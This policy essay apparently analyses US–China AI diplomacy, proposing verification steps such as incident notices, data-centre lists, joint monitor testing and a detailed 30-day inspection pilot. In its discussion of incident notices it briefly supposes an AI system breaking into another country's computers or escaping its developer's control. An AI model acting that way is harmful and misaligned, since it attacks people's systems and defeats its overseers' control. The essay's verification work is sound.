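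The two most striking claims about Shenzhen came from American officials after the talks. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. The same day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The day before, he had told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*.

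| Commitment | Date of the statement | Who has stated it |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | September | Both governments, in writing |
| A channel for AI incidents | 26 September | Both governments |
| Exchange of practices for testing models | 10 November | Bessent, in prepared remarks |
| Closer coordination on AI safety risks | 19 November | China's readout |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | 20 November | Bessent, on television |
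| "Joint guardrails" | 20 November | Trump, at a press conference |

The military commitment would be very hard to check even if both governments put it in writing. A weapon that waits for an officer's approval can have the same hardware as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. A limit on chips at least applies to objects an inspector can count.

The leaders may discuss AI again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, where they are expected to meet privately, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. The action plan would be an obvious place for a first commitment on verification, but as of 4 December neither government had publicly proposed one.

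### Whether to negotiate at all

Researchers such as Scher and Thiergart want governments to develop verification before they need it, because most methods will take years. But engineers need to know what rule they are building for. A monitor that tells training from inference is little use if the eventual agreement permits training up to a certain size. Engineers also need access to Chinese chips and data centres, which only Beijing can grant. Research and diplomacy therefore have to proceed together, and the first agreements should cover the research.

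Many members of Congress care most about denying China chips. Democrats used the September summit to warn against loosening restrictions on chip sales, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, and both parties have supported the chip measures in the defence bill. China has far fewer accelerators than the United States, and these lawmakers can reasonably fear that Beijing would demand chips in exchange for talking. Trump gave the usual reply on 20 November, when he said he could accept selling China no chips at all, but "they'll make them themselves". An early agreement on verification doesn't have to settle this dispute. Engineers can test a power monitor on chips that each country already has, so Congress could support the test and still ban every new sale.

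Not everyone in Congress wants to protect the American lead. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants the United States to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence. The administration rejects such measures. Bessent calls the lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios says dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". His objection applies more to a permanent international agency than to two governments testing a device for a few months.

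The main evidence that Beijing rejects a slowdown is Trump's claim that it shares his position. Xi's statements are consistent with that claim but don't confirm it. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, he said in September that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that humans must keep control of AI. He didn't propose a limit on development. Beijing also opposes the November rule on chip rentals and would be very unlikely to welcome an agreement that kept American controls as they are.

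Beijing also has reason to be cautious about a freeze, which it could see as a way to make the American lead permanent. China has about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, compared with 72 per cent for the United States. Chinese commentary already applies this reasoning to nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) includes the argument that China's arsenal is too small for three-way negotiations with the United States and Russia to be fair. A limit on the size of each training run would be easier for China to accept than a limit on total chips, because it would apply equally to both countries and let China keep adding chips.

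Chinese scholars have been more positive about cooperation than about American intentions. A commentary published by Fudan University (2026) after the May summit says "the prospects for China–U.S. cooperation on AI remain promising" over the long term. In *Global Times*' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo, who heads Fudan's Institute of International Studies, said after Shenzhen that working teams should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. In the same article, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization said the United States must deal with the harm done by its new chip rule. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, which is close to how Bessent describes American policy. None of these comments deals with inspections, and *Global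 Times*, a state newspaper, chooses which scholars to interview.

In July 2026, staff at AI companies asked for tools to pace development. These tools don't commit anyone to slowing down, so people who disagree about a slowdown can still agree to build them. The staff also know better than most diplomats what could be hidden in a data centre. But most of their employers are ahead in AI, and a Chinese official could suspect that the leading companies want rules that preserve their lead. A device that Chinese engineers had helped to design, and that monitored American data centres too, would best address that suspicion.

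### Five possible first agreements

In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, thinks Trump and Xi may want to begin with "something relatively easy" and build trust from there. He was comparing farm trade with AI and chip controls, but AI agreements also differ greatly in difficulty.

| First agreement | What each side discloses | Checks needed | How a party could cheat | If talks collapse |
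|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | That an incident happened, and what the other side should do | Comparison with public reports and intelligence | Stay silent, or call an attack an accident | Each side loses a warning |
| Lists of large data centres | Location, owner and power supply | Satellite images; a few visits | Leave out a site | The rival keeps the list |
| Joint testing of devices | Designs, test results and known flaws | Each side attacks the devices itself | Find a flaw and keep it secret | Each side knows more about evading the devices |
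| Pilot at one site in each country | One site's chips and the kinds of work they do | Counts, monitors and sample repeats | Behave well at that site only | The rival keeps what it learned about one site |
| Limit on large training runs | All large groups of chips and their work | Every method, in both countries | Hide chips, or split up a run | Either side can start a forbidden run at once |

Incident notices are the easiest option because both governments have already agreed to the channel. They still have to decide what to report. A workable definition of an incident might cover any case in which an AI system breaks into computers in the other country, or in which its developer loses control of it. The notice could give the time and the affected systems without describing the model. If American agencies traced an attack to a Chinese system and had received no notice, they would know that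 China had failed to send one, but not whether Beijing had known about the attack. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it. The notices would reveal nothing about chips, but the same officials could later handle disputes about inspections.

Exchanging lists of data centres would help the two governments count each other's chips. Each list could include every site above 10 megawatts, roughly the size that satellites can already recognise, so it would reveal few sites that the other side couldn't find. If American analysts had identified 55 such sites in China and only 52 were on Beijing's list, they could ask about the other three. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, so deep hostility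 doesn't rule out such an exchange.

Generals in both countries would worry that a list of data centres was also a list of targets, and it couldn't be withdrawn once shared. If the list included chip models, Beijing would also worry that Washington could use it to look for smuggled chips, so the first version could leave the models out. An American list would cover only some of the chips that American companies control, because many are abroad. Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres outside the country, which would make the list more complete if he followed through.

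Joint testing on a publicly released model requires the least disclosure of any step that would directly improve verification. But either side could hide the flaws it finds. If Chinese engineers discovered that a certain pattern of work gets past the monitor, they could report it or save it for a future secret training run, and American engineers would have the same choice. To make hiding flaws less useful, the two governments could publish the monitor's design and pay researchers anywhere in the world who find them.

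Unofficial groups could start on this before the governments do. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of meetings at think tanks and universities where American and Chinese experts discuss the dangers of AI. These experts can compare published designs, but they can't authorise anyone to attach a device in a working data centre.

A limit on large training runs is the only one of the five that would restrain AI development, but it is also the riskiest to start with. Inspectors would need a reliable count of each country's chips, and estimates for China differ by more than a million H100-equivalents. The agreement's collapse would also be dangerous. If one government left with 100,000 H100s ready, the other would have about a month to respond before the first finished a training run of 10^26 operations, and less if the run had started in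 secret.

Joint testing is probably the best first step after the incident channel. A failure would do little harm, and testing takes the longest, so delaying it would delay everything else. It also has to come before a pilot, which needs monitors that both sides have examined. However, either government could take part in harmless tests for years and use them as an excuse to avoid commitments. The testing agreement should therefore set a date by which the governments will either approve a pilot or publish their reasons for refusing.

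### A pilot at one site in each country

Suppose the tests succeed and the governments agree to a 30-day pilot with one rule, that each site may run finished models but may not train any. The only exception is for test jobs that a joint team plants to check whether the monitors detect them. The team has members from both countries and no contact with the inspectors who read the monitors. The numbers below are illustrative, and engineers would have to adjust them after the tests.

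To choose the sites, each government nominates three civilian data halls with about 1,000 accelerators, and the other government picks one. The host can keep its secrets out of all three but can't be sure which one the inspectors will visit. The United States offers a hall in Texas with 1,024 H100s, and China offers one in Guizhou province with 1,024 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Both chips are a few years old, so the inspectors will learn little about the latest hardware. The Texas hall could do about 10^24 operations in 30 days of continuous use at the speed assumed earlier. That is 1 per cent of 10^26, so even a host that deceived the inspectors completely would gain very little.

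A week before the pilot starts, each host declares the serial number and position of every chip, the power and network cables, and the kinds of models it will run. With so few chips, inspectors can check every serial number. American inspectors may need the US government's permission to work with Ascend chips, and Chinese operators may need the Ministry of Commerce's permission to admit foreign officials. The pilot agreement should commit each government to grant any permissions needed before anyone travels.

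A factory that both sides have inspected then delivers 200 power monitors to each site. Each site needs 128, one for each of its eight-chip servers. The inspector and the host each choose 36 monitors to dismantle, using a random number they generated together, and they install the rest. If someone had altered 10 of the 200 monitors, the inspector's sample would have about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. The host would have the same chance of picking at least one if 10 monitors had been set up to spy on the site.

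The inspectors spend the first days recording permitted work while they control what the chips run. The 30-day test then begins on the same day in both countries. The monitors send their readings to a locked computer at the site. Each hour, the computer shows the inspectors one result, "consistent" or "not consistent" with the declared work, so they receive only 720 bits over the whole test.

In 40 of the 720 hours, the joint team has the operator run a training job on at least 16 servers, sometimes disguised as inference. On three days, the team also has the operator remove a server. Before the test, the team commits to the schedule by giving both governments a hash of it. Without these planted violations, 30 days of "consistent" results could mean either that the host was honest or that the monitors didn't work.

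Both governments sign the pass and fail criteria before they choose the sites.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Planted training | Inspectors detect at least 36 of 40 hours | They detect 35 or fewer |
| False alarms | No more than 7 in the other 680 hours | 8 or more |
| Removed servers | Inspectors notice all three within a week | They miss one, or notice it late |
| Secrecy | The host finds no data leaving except the agreed answers | Any other data leaves |
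| Tampering | All seals and monitors are intact at the end | Any unexplained damage or change |
| Access | The host admits inspectors within 24 hours of each request | Any refusal or longer delay |
| Disputes | The two sides settle each one within 14 days | Any dispute stays open longer |

The detection limit should give a good monitoring system a fair chance of passing and stop most bad ones. A system that truly detects 95 per cent of the disguised test hours has about a 95 per cent chance of passing, while one that detects only 80 per cent has about an 8 per cent chance. These figures assume that each hour is an independent test. That assumption fails if one disguise defeats the system every time, so the joint team should report the results for each disguise separately.

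On day 17, the computer in Texas reports three "not consistent" hours in a row, involving 24 servers. The Chinese inspectors suspect a hidden training run. The American operator says a customer was processing very long documents. At full use, 192 H100s could do only about 8 × 10^20 operations in three hours, so the job can't have been dangerous. But the two sides still have to settle whether the monitor or the operator was wrong, so they follow a procedure they agreed on beforehand.

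1. Within a day, the joint team opens its schedule for those hours only and confirms that it had planted nothing. The operator seals its records of the work, and both sides keep a hash of the records.
2. Within three days, the operator explains in writing which model was running and what kind of requests it received.
3. Within seven days, the operator repeats a random sample of the requests on the same servers. Equipment that both sides trust checks that the answers match the sealed records, while the monitors record the current.
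4. If doubt remains, a panel with two engineers from each country and one from a third country examines the original readings in a secured room. By day 14, it reports "explained", "unexplained" or "violation", and nothing else.

The answers match, and the long documents produce the same unusual pattern of current. The inspectors accept the explanation and count the three hours as false alarms, which leaves four before the site fails. Engineers add long documents to the reference recordings for future inspections, but they don't rescore the pilot. If the pattern had not returned, the panel would have had to decide. A ruling of "unexplained" would settle the dispute in time but count as a failure of the site, because otherwise a host could escape any accusation by keeping poor records.

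The response to a failure should depend on its cause. If the monitors miss too many planted jobs, engineers improve the monitors and try again. A refusal to admit inspectors is a political failure that better equipment won't fix. Either government may withdraw at any time, which ends the pilot at both sites. The inspectors then leave within two days, and both sides watch technicians destroy the monitors and the locked computer's storage. Each government will still know what its inspectors saw in the other's hall, so each should choose a hall it can safely show.

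Passing the test at both sites would show that the equipment works on two kinds of chip and that each government will let the other's inspectors in. Chips elsewhere would still be unchecked, and a government planning to cheat would have good reason to comply for 30 days in a hall it had nominated. A more demanding version of the test would let the inspecting government choose any site from lists the two governments had exchanged and give the host only a few days' notice.
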